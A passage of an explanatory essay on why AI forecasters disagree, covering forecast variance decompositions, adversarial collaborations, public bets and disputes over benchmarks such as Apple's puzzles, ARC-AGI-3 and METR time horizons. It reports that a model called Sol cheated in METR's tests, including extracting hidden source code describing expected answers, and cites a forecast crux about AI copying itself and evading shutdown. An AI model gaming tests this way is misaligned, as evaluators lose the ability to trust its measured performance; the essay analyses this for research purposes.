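Two people's growth forecasts can differ because they disagree about AI, about its effects, or about both. Suppose expert A gives rapid progress a 20% chance and expects growth of 3.5% if it happens. Expert B gives it a 60% chance and expects 6%. Both expect 2% otherwise. Their overall forecasts are:

A: 0.2 × 3.5% + 0.8 × 2% = 2.3%

B: 0.6 × 6% + 0.4 × 2% = 4.4%

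To find out where the gap of 2.1 points comes from, we can change A's beliefs to B's one at a time.

| A's beliefs | A's forecast | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.3% | |
| With B's probability | 2.9% | 0.6 points |
| With B's growth | 2.8% | 0.5 points |
| With both | 4.4% | 2.1 points |

The two separate changes add up to 1.1 points. The other 1.0 point of the gap appears only when A changes both beliefs, because a higher chance of rapid progress matters more if its effect is larger. This part of the gap therefore comes from the two disagreements combined.

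Someone who wanted to show that the experts disagree mainly about AI could change the growth figure first, which adds 0.5 points, and attribute the remaining 1.6 to the probability. Someone who wanted to show the opposite could change the probability first and attribute the remaining 1.5 to the growth figure. Both calculations are correct, so any claim about what "mainly" drives a disagreement depends partly on the method.

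### Splitting up the economists' disagreement

Karger and colleagues treated all forecasters alike. They fitted a probability curve to each person's forecasts, combined the slow and moderate scenarios into one, and pooled the curves. They measured the spread of the pooled forecasts by variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and divided that variance into four parts.

| Share of the variance in economists' forecasts | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Share of adults in the workforce, 2050 |
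|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the spread is uncertainty that individual economists admit to, so the typical economist isn't defending a precise number. Nearly all the remaining disagreement is about how a given level of AI would affect the economy. Karger and colleagues reject Cunningham's view on this evidence.

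We can see how the method works by applying it to A and B. Disagreement about which scenario will happen is:

variance of the probabilities × (difference in average growth between the scenarios)²

A and B put the chance of rapid progress at 20% and 60%. Each figure is 0.2 from their average of 0.4, so the variance is 0.04. The method gives B three times A's weight in the rapid scenario because B thinks it three times as likely. Weighted average growth in that scenario is 5.375%, which is 3.375 percentage points higher than in the other scenario. Disagreement about the chance of rapid progress is then 0.04 × 3.375², or about 0.46. Disagreement about its effects is the weighted variance of the two growth figures, 1.17, multiplied by the average chance of rapid progress, 0.4, or about 0.47. The method would therefore divide A and B's disagreement almost equally between the chance of rapid progress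 and its effects.

The real economists' result is so lopsided because they expect rapid progress to add little to growth. Their figures imply that average growth in 2030 is only about one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than in the others. The middle half of economists put the chance of rapid progress between about 7% and 20%. If rapid progress adds one point, moving from 7% to 20% raises a growth forecast by just 0.13 points. If it added 15 points, the same move would raise the forecast by about two points. This part of the variance would then be 225 times as large, because the formula squares the difference.

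Cunningham could therefore be right about people who expect explosive growth, even though Karger and colleagues are right about the economists they surveyed. Two people who expect explosive growth could make very different economic forecasts just because one expects powerful AI sooner. The timing should matter much less to the forecasts of economists who doubt that growth will be explosive.

A second survey supports the finding about economists. In February 2026, the LEAP panel answered a shorter version of the questions. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, double the figure in the main study, but the median growth forecast for 2030 was still 2.5%. If growth forecasts depended on beliefs about AI, we would expect the panel's forecast to be noticeably higher.

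However, "disagreement about the outcome within a scenario" isn't always disagreement about AI's effects. For growth in 2030, about two-thirds of it comes from the combined slow and moderate scenario, where economists might disagree about trade wars, immigration or an ageing population. They might also disagree about whether slow or moderate progress is more likely, which the method wrongly counts as disagreement about outcomes. This error is probably small, because the economists' median growth forecasts for the slow and moderate scenarios were only 0.6 points apart. Disagreement within the rapid scenario alone still accounts for 5.6% of the variance, far more than the 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario will happen.

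### Does this rule out self-interest?

The AI experts expected somewhat more long-run growth than the economists, with a median forecast for 2050 that was 1.8 points higher if progress is rapid. If the value of people's shares determined their forecasts, AI company employees should expect much more growth than everyone else. The middle half of the AI experts' forecasts also ranged from 3.1% to 10%, and an interest they all share can't explain why they disagree so much with one another. The public, few of whom work in AI, gave rapid progress the highest chance of any group.

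This is evidence against the crudest version of the charge, that people's jobs determine what they believe about AI. It is weaker evidence about individuals, because people in the same job can have different motives. For example, one employee may own valuable shares while another has publicly warned of a bubble. Karger and colleagues didn't measure these interests.

The comparison is also weak evidence about AI companies, because nearly half of the "AI experts" were policy researchers at think tanks. Sacher and colleagues, in the survey mentioned earlier, found a much wider gap on capabilities between Anthropic's staff and the public. Only 121 of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues contacted were in the final sample, and the people most certain that AI will soon transform everything may have been the least willing to spend eight hours on a survey. Only two famous economists, the group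 whose reputations are most at stake, took part.

The groups may also have agreed because the survey prominently displayed past growth rates to all of them. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants stuck too closely to those rates. If so, the medians of 2.4% and 2.5% partly reflect the survey's design, which could have hidden differences between the groups. Payment did little to counter this, because Karger and colleagues paid people for taking part and gave prizes for the best explanations, not for accuracy.

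The wording of the scenarios causes a different problem, because the rapid scenario includes both brilliant software and capable robots, and participants were free to imagine one arriving without the other. One person might also picture AI that only just meets the description, while another pictures something far beyond it. Their different growth forecasts would then look like a disagreement about economics when they were thinking of different machines. Karger and colleagues read the participants' explanations and think this had a limited effect. Those who departed from the description mostly did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in software and slower progress in robots.

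The analysis also removed some of the most extreme views. When Karger and colleagues pooled the growth forecasts, they capped them at 10%, although some experts expected much more. They also left out people whose answers they couldn't fit together, which excluded 22% of the AI experts' forecasts for growth in 2030.

Even if people disagree mainly about AI's economic effects, their beliefs may still be motivated. They can check claims about what AI can do against each new model, but they will have to wait decades to check a forecast of growth in 2050. This lets them believe what suits them about growth without denying any evidence about AI. An economist who has spent her career modeling gradual change can accept every new AI result and still expect little economic effect. An engineer with shares in an AI company can admit that today's agents are unreliable and still expect agents to transform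 the economy.

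## Do opponents converge when they compare reasons or bet?

People who disagree about the economy of 2050 won't learn who is right for a long time, but they can compare reasons now or bet on something that will happen sooner. We might expect honest people who do this to end up closer together. Since 2022, researchers have had people who disagree about AI argue for months, and the participants' views hardly changed. Whether that counts against their honesty depends on how an honest person should respond when someone equally sensible disagrees.

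### Why honest people shouldn't agree to disagree

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two rational people with the same prior must assign the same probability to a claim if their probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. This holds even if they never share their evidence.

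Suppose Ann and Bob both start at 50% that a new AI model will pass a hard exam, and each privately runs one independent trial. A good trial is three times as likely if the model will pass as if it won't, and a bad trial is three times as likely if it won't. Ann's trial goes well, so she moves to 75%. Bob's goes badly, so he moves to 25%. Once they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both reach the same odds:

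1 × 3 × ⅓ = 1, or 50%

If both trials had gone well, each person would have said 75% and then moved to 90% (odds of 9 to 1). So comparing opinions isn't the same as averaging them.

People reveal information even when they hear an opponent's estimate and don't change their own. Suppose someone draws a card numbered 1 to 9, and Ann and Bob each estimate the probability that it is a 3 or a 4. Ann learns only whether it is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Bob learns only whether it is in 1–4, 5–8 or 9. The card is a 1, so Ann says one-third and Bob says one-half. At first, neither learns anything new about the card from the other's answer. But if the card were a 4, Ann would have known it was in 4–6 and would have learned from Bob's answer that it was in 1–4, so she would now be certain it was a 4. When she says one-third again, Bob can rule out the 4, and he moves to one-third too.

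Real people knowingly disagree all the time. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, a paper from the early 2000s, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson explain this partly by each person's prior belief that he reasons better than others. People disapprove of such priors in others, so Cowen and Hanson conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest. They use "dishonest" to mean that people break the standards they apply to others, perhaps without noticing, rather than that they lie.

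The usual objection is that people have different priors for respectable reasons. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls Aumann's assumption of identical priors problematic. But anyone can use a different prior as an excuse, as Little's honest doubles showed. It is also a weak excuse for someone who knows her prior came from an accident, such as whom she studied with, because her opponent's prior may have come from a similar accident.

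People also can't always share their reasons. An AI company employee who has seen confidential results can state her probability, but outsiders can't tell how much of it comes from the results and how much from optimism. Time is a limit too. Ann had to allow for only one trial, whereas two people arguing about AI have each read thousands of things, and neither has time to work out everything that the other's confidence implies. Disagreement after one conversation therefore proves very little, though it is harder to excuse after 80 hours.

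### Paying people to persuade each other

The 2022 tournament rewarded participants for persuading others as well as for accuracy. Yet few participants, even the most active, changed their minds over its five months, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

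Participants who commented on the announcement mostly blamed the format. They argued in written threads with a dozen or so largely anonymous teammates. One recalled that he often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten his own reasoning by then. Another suspected that strong team identities made people stubborn. A commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

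The numbers may also be less reliable than they look. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute thought the format would affect the tournament's participants less, but nobody had tested this on them.

### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

The institute then tried a better format, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The question was again whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Although this is a dispute about danger, much of it concerns what AI will be able to do.

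Eleven participants were sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants argued on a forum and held video calls in pairs, usually with a moderator. On the calls, each had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also questioned specialists and read the main arguments for worrying about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

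The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even these small shifts overstate how well persuasion worked. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, and the group's mean fell.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain this very well. At the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and these lists largely matched the lists each side had written of its own.

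The two sides also agreed about some of AI's future abilities. The table shows their median probabilities, for 2030 unless another date appears.

| | Worried | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| A milestone in AI coding | 65% | 70% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% |
| AI creates and deploys new AI software by itself | 10% | 2% |
| AI becomes 100 times more efficient within a month | 15% | 2% |
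| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% |
| World economy grows by more than 15% in a year, by 2070 | 43% | 2% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work, by 2100 | 88% | 90% |

The sceptics were slightly more optimistic than the worried participants about AI's ability to code and twice as optimistic about its ability to do mathematics, so they were not in denial about what AI could learn to do. The two groups disagreed about whether AI would act by itself or speed up its own development. They disagreed even more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median worried participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450.

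### What would bring them together?

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers might move the two sides closer. They forecast the answers to the most promising ones and estimated the risk of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The best crux was whether METR or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown.

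Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

| Chance of catastrophe | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake thought a positive finding 15% likely and Yael thought it 31.5% likely, which combine to about 22.2%. The gap they should expect afterwards is therefore:

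0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

The best crux in the project would narrow this pair's gap of nearly 23 points by about one point, or by just over 5% on the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues prefer. The gap would narrow only if testers found no dangerous abilities, because Yael would then worry less. If testers did find them, the pair would disagree more than before.

Some popular topics had no effect on the median member of either group. One was whether the American economy would grow by an average of 4% a year until 2030. Many participants thought growth had little to do with the danger, or that 4% was too ordinary to mean anything.

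The sceptics' tiny estimates partly explain why nothing would move them far. An honest forecaster must expect her revisions to average out to zero, so if she puts the probability at 0.1%, she can see at most a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%.

A different result looks worse for both sides. Each group's most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people on its own side would change their minds. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the worried group's median estimate would drop to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change their estimates at all. The worried group gave somewhat more weight to superforecasters, though still much less than to its own experts.

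The two groups behaved very differently from Ann and Bob. Neither treated its opponents' opinions as good evidence, a habit Cowen and Hanson call dishonest. One sceptic said he wasn't sure why a change in those researchers' thinking should convince him if their current thinking didn't. That is reasonable if he has examined their thinking and found it bad, but his opponents could say the same about him. Rosenberg and colleagues don't know whether reasoning, temperament, training or social incentives kept the groups' views apart.

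AI forecasters may not be unusually stubborn. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had run joint studies with their academic opponents whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave complicated answers. Those scholars had also collected new data together, whereas the AI forecasters had mostly exchanged arguments.

### Conditional forecasts about faster AI research

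A smaller study came closer to finding a good crux. In 2025 METR worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting. The question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute includes both computing power and better algorithms, counting an improvement in algorithms as the extra computing power the old ones would have needed to do as well.

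The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When asked to assume that AI could outdo human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts moved to 20.5% and the superforecasters to 18%, which closed most of the gap. Day-long research tasks were much less useful as a crux, since many participants already expected AI to beat people at them by 2027.

On this question, most of the disagreement was about whether AI would be able to do long research projects, which people will be able to check. But the experts and superforecasters still disagreed about the effects on society. METR asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' median forecast was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming that progress became three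 or even ten times as fast didn't close that gap.

The two groups may have been imagining different things. Experts generally took threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters disagreed among themselves about whether it did. There were also only 18 people, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude, so a few different answers could have changed the medians considerably.

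### Common ground between two famous forecasts

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the best-known critics of *AI 2027*, published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month. It argues that AI will change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. They published a joint statement that November, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

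Both camps think that AI will be at least as important as the internet, that it could beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that it might still fail to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They agree that nobody has solved the problem of making AI behave as people intend, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that companies should let outsiders audit their models. They also think that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous.

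The two camps' central agreement is that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, but that the world won't be normal at all if companies build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. They define it as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Neither camp expected it before 2029. The three *AI 2027* signatories gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

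The two sides still disagree about how AI gets there. The *AI 2027* camp thinks AI will probably automate AI research within a decade and then improve very quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan think strong AGI can't be developed in a laboratory alone, because it would need slow feedback from the real world. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. They also doubt that a superhuman score on programming benchmarks means AI can replace programmers. The *AI 2027* camp accepts that there is a gap between scoring well and replacing programmers but thinks it is smaller.

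This agreement is real progress, though some of it was easy to reach. Saying that something is "possible" by 2028 commits nobody to much, and almost anyone would grant that a machine able to do everything would change the world. Before the joint statement, Kapoor and Narayanan had explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views.

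Opponents can also be wrong together. The joint statement predicts that AI won't be able to discover new science independently in early 2029. But Cotra reported that AI agents had solved open problems in mathematics by August 2026. The prediction already looks doubtful, whether or not mathematics counts as science here.

### What a bet reveals

Bets give people a reason to say what they really think. Suppose someone risks an amount a to win an amount b, and thinks she will win with probability p. She expects to gain p × b and to lose (1 − p) × a, so if she cares only about the money, she should accept only if:

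p ≥ a / (a + b)

Someone who risks $300 to win $100 must think she has at least a 75% chance of winning. Her opponent, who risks $100 to win $300, must think he has at least a 25% chance. The bet puts a lower limit on each person's confidence, but it doesn't measure how far apart they are, because she might think her chance is 76% or 99%.

Small stakes weaken even these limits. A pundit who thinks he has a 40% chance of winning an even $100 bet expects to lose $20, which is a small price for publicity. If the bet is $10,000, he expects to lose $2,000 and may reconsider.

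People also bet to protect themselves, and these bets don't show what they expect. An engineer with shares in an AI company might bet against AI as insurance, because the bet pays when his shares do badly. A translator who fears for her job might bet on AI for the same reason.

Refusing to bet is also weak evidence. If AI makes everyone rich, a dollar won by betting on AI may be worth less to the winner. If it is worth half as much, a believer should refuse an even bet unless she is at least two-thirds sure of winning, so someone who honestly gives AI a 60% chance will decline.

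### Two bets on AI

In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI. Besiroglu wins if by 2030 AI working on its own, at a cost comparable to that of human experts, can write papers that Litt judges to be as good as the best few published in 2025. Litt gave him three-to-one odds, so he must have thought AI had at most a 25% chance.

In February 2026 Litt wrote in *Mathematics in the Library of Babel* that he expected to lose his bet with Besiroglu. In 11 months, the odds he gave Besiroglu of being right had risen from at most 1 to 3 to better than even, so he treated the new evidence as over three times more probable if Besiroglu was right than if he was wrong. He announced this change against his own interest, about four years before the deadline, when he could have kept quiet. Because he had accepted odds in public, everyone could see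 how much his view had changed.

The terms may still be hard to apply. If the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis holds up, it is surely good enough, but a mathematician worked on it with Claude, so it may not count as AI's own work. The agents Cotra describes found proofs themselves but reportedly couldn't write them up well enough.

At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, agreed on a list of ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At these stakes, Brundage should be at least 91% sure of winning, while Marcus needs only a 9% chance. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how sceptical Marcus is from his acceptance. Brundage could have made the offer while less than 91% sure, because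 a donation to charity isn't a complete loss to the donor.

The bet is still open. By the end of 2025, no system had managed more than four of the tasks, which left AI two years to manage at least four more. Some of the tasks are fairly concrete, such as turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. But three of the ten are to write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so even if it does the other seven, he needs the judges to decide that it has done at least one of these three.

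## When is changing the test fair, and when is it evasion?

Marcus and Brundage wrote down their ten tasks in advance, so neither can easily change the test once the results come in. Few people who argue about AI have done this. AI researchers have complained since at least the 1970s that whenever a machine does something that seemed to require intelligence, critics decide that it never required intelligence. This complaint is known as the "AI effect", and the computer scientist Larry Tesler is usually credited with summarizing it as "intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

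Sceptics reply that the earlier test was a poor proxy for intelligence, and that nobody could know this until a machine passed it. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. When IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996, Hofstadter said he now realised that chess didn't require thought. He had a good reason to change his test, because Deep Blue won by searching through huge numbers of positions and couldn't do anything except play chess.

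Changing a test after seeing the result amounts to changing the likelihood ratio. Suppose a doubter gives a 10% chance that a system has general ability. He thinks it would pass a test 50% of the time if it did, and 5% of the time if it didn't. A pass is then 10 times as likely with general ability as without it, so seeing one should raise his estimate to about 53%. If he decides after the pass that a system without general ability had a 40% chance of passing all along, the ratio falls to 1.25 and his estimate rises only to 12%. This revision is fair if he has learned how the system passed, as Hofstadter had, but it is an excuse if he has learned only that it passed.

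Optimists do the same thing in the other direction. They can lower the bar, as Musk did when a single mathematical proof convinced him that superintelligence had arrived. They can also quote the most favourable of several scores, or treat one benchmark as proof of AGI.

### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a paper by Apple researchers, reported that "reasoning models", which write out long working before they answer, fail completely once a puzzle gets big enough. It tested them on four puzzles that could be made harder step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless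 his own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved swapping checkers and restacking blocks. The models had to list every move and couldn't use tools.

On small puzzles, ordinary versions of the models matched or beat the reasoning versions. The reasoning versions did better on medium puzzles, and on large ones the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also wrote shorter reasoning, though they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

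*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply to Apple's researchers written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. Apple's researchers had marked models wrong for not solving these impossible puzzles. Lawsen also blamed models' failures on limits on answer length. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk tower, instead of a list of its 32,767 moves, they nearly always got it right, though the test was small.

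The argument about length has held up less well. Lawsen's first version assumed that models rewrite the whole list of moves at every step, which would leave room for only six or seven disks, close to where the models failed. Readers objected that models don't do this. At about ten tokens (small pieces of text) per move, the list for eight disks takes 2,550 of the 64,000 tokens allowed. Lawsen corrected the calculation but kept the conclusion, now arguing that the models chose to stop early.

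Apple's researchers dropped the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but defended their other results. They noted that with eight disks, models typically made their first wrong move around move 40 of 255, so the models weren't just cutting a long answer short. They also said that models failed at River Crossing even with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

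Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) then tested both claims on a different model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, which removed the problem of length, but Gemini still failed at about eight disks. In River Crossing, it solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs when a solution existed, and it had little trouble with two-person boats, the kind Apple had used for three pairs. So the failure at River Crossing doesn't hold for reasoning models in general. Gemini attempted each puzzle only ten times, so the results are approximate.

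Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a duller explanation for the collapse. They argue that small errors build up inside the model as the task gets longer, until they push it to a wrong answer. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: r, which measures the noise, and the number of ways in which an answer can plausibly go wrong. If we set the second number to two, the accuracy on a task of c steps is:

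accuracy = 1 − e^(−1 / (r × c²))

With r at 0.0001, accuracy is 98% for 50 steps, 63% for 100, 22% for 200 and 6% for 400. This looks like a collapse, although only the length of the task has changed. The formula fitted the results well on most of the eight kinds of task they tried, including the Tower of Hanoi. It didn't fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition until they told the model to follow a fixed method. Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, so he has an interest in this explanation.

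Raju and Netrapalli also gave their models the algorithm, and accuracy still fell. Shojaee and colleagues take this as a sign that models can't follow logical steps, while Raju and Netrapalli take it as a sign that reasoning isn't the problem, because the algorithm left nothing to work out. They partly disagree about whether carrying out instructions counts as reasoning.

If small errors are the cause, catching them should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) split the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi into its 1,048,575 separate moves. For each move, the system collected answers from a model until one led by a set number of votes. According to their formula, if a single answer is right 99% of the time, a four-vote lead cuts the chance of a wrong move to about one in 96 million. The system finished without an error, using fairly small models.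 But people had specified the steps, and Meyerson and colleagues agree that a single model working alone would fail.

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that the accuracy of two leading models, Sol and Opus, still collapsed on long logic problems when they had no tools, and that letting them run code greatly reduced the collapse. So Apple's observation about long, exact procedures still holds, but the suggestion of a fundamental barrier has much less support.

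Banning tools is fair if we want to know what a model can do unaided. Shojaee and colleagues compare themselves to a teacher who makes students do integrals by hand. But results without tools are weak evidence of how well AI would do a job in which it has a computer. Lawsen's substitute test is also flawed, because writing a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise that the models had probably seen in training.

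### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published two sets of scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores differ because each set used a different harness, the software that connects the model to the game. On the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's features to carry the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to compress long conversations.

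| How much the model reasons | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the benchmark's ceiling with 99.9%. The technology news site The Next Web reports in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that OpenAI used this score to declare the AGI era. The site also admits that its own early coverage compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, which is still a very large jump.

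ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, and as efficiently. It pointed out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

Sceptics would be wrong to dismiss the 99.9% as a trick, because any developer can use the features behind it, as TNW notes, and people who play the games also remember their reasoning between moves. The standard harness is better for comparing models, while the adapter is closer to how people would use Astra. TNW's headline goes too far in crediting the harness instead of the model, since software that preserves a model's reasoning can't work out the rules of a game. Running Sol through the same adapter would show how much of the improvement is due to Astra.

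OpenAI chose the highest score in the table for its published post. According to TNW, the draft it sent to journalists gave 98.6%, which matches the score at maximum reasoning. The difference is tiny, but an optimist who always reports the best of 12 results will overstate what AI can do.

### Three time horizons for one model

When METR measured Sol's time horizon in June 2026, Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

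The result depends on what METR does with those attempts. The last column of the table shows why with an invented example. A model tries a long task ten times, and it succeeds honestly three times, fails three times and cheats four times.

| Cheating counts as | Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Success rate in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 30% |
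| Nothing (METR discards the attempt) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 50% |
| Success | Over 270 hours | | 70% |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, by this rule, Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A sceptic could quote 11.3 hours and an enthusiast 270 from the same tests. METR (2026) also calculated a third figure by discarding the attempts in which Sol cheated, but it doesn't consider any of the three robust. The 11.3-hour figure assumes that Sol would have failed every task on which it cheated, and the 270-hour figure gives it full credit for work it didn't do as intended. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks.

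METR instead relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and judged that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had supplied some of those scores and had to approve the post before publication. METR says that it didn't change its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information.

### When the benchmark is wrong

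Flaws in a test can also make AI look worse than it is. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). Of the benchmark's 500 problems, OpenAI checked 138 that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, so a model that solved all 500 correctly might score only about 84%.

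The forecasts for 2025 in *AI 2027* (85%) and AI Digest's survey (88%) were too high, but flaws in the benchmark may account for part of the error. However, the audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which could have raised their scores.

*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems in June 2026. If an answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem gets no credit. Anyone comparing an old score with a new one therefore has to check that both come from the same version of the benchmark.

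### Telling a fair objection from an excuse

It helps to know whether a critic raised the objection before seeing the result. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a top score wouldn't prove AGI, so it can't have invented this objection to deny Astra credit. But a late objection can still be correct, as when Lawsen noticed after Apple's paper came out that some of its crossings were impossible. An early objection can also be worthless, because a critic who lists enough objections will always have one ready. Even a sensible rule can go out of date. Before testing Sol, METR chose to count cheating as failure, but Sol cheated so much that its score partly measures its honesty instead of its skill.

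A fair critic also applies the objection to results he likes. Someone who dismisses Astra's 99.9% because the software helped should ask whether the ban on tools held back the models in Apple's study. An enthusiast who blames faulty tests for low scores on SWE-bench Verified should also mention, as OpenAI did, that models had seen some of the problems. Still, it makes sense to check surprising results harder than others. METR had good reason to be wary of a figure of 270 hours when Sol's other scores showed no such leap. But people who dislike a result will give the same reason for doubting it, and they will be slow to notice when AI really does leap ahead.

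The most useful objections predict a failure that someone can measure. If models failed the Tower of Hanoi because the answers were too long, asking for a few moves at a time should have fixed it, and with Gemini it didn't. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people to solve an unfamiliar game. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize reported that its expectation had been wrong. However, critics may concentrate on failures that are easy to measure but don't matter much. A model that loses track of 20 disks may still do an accountant's work well if it has a spreadsheet. ARC Prize's remaining objection, that real life is messier than its games, is much harder to test but probably more important.

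Critics should also say what would satisfy them, as Marcus did in his bet with Brundage. ARC Prize has partly done this by saying that a future AGI should be able to solve its games on the standard harness, which is a necessary condition for AGI but not a sufficient one. However, companies can train their models to meet a public target, and a pass then means less. The target may also be a bad one. Hofstadter chose chess, and if he had stuck to it, he would have had to call Deep Blue generally intelligent.

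## How can a non-expert weigh experts who disagree?

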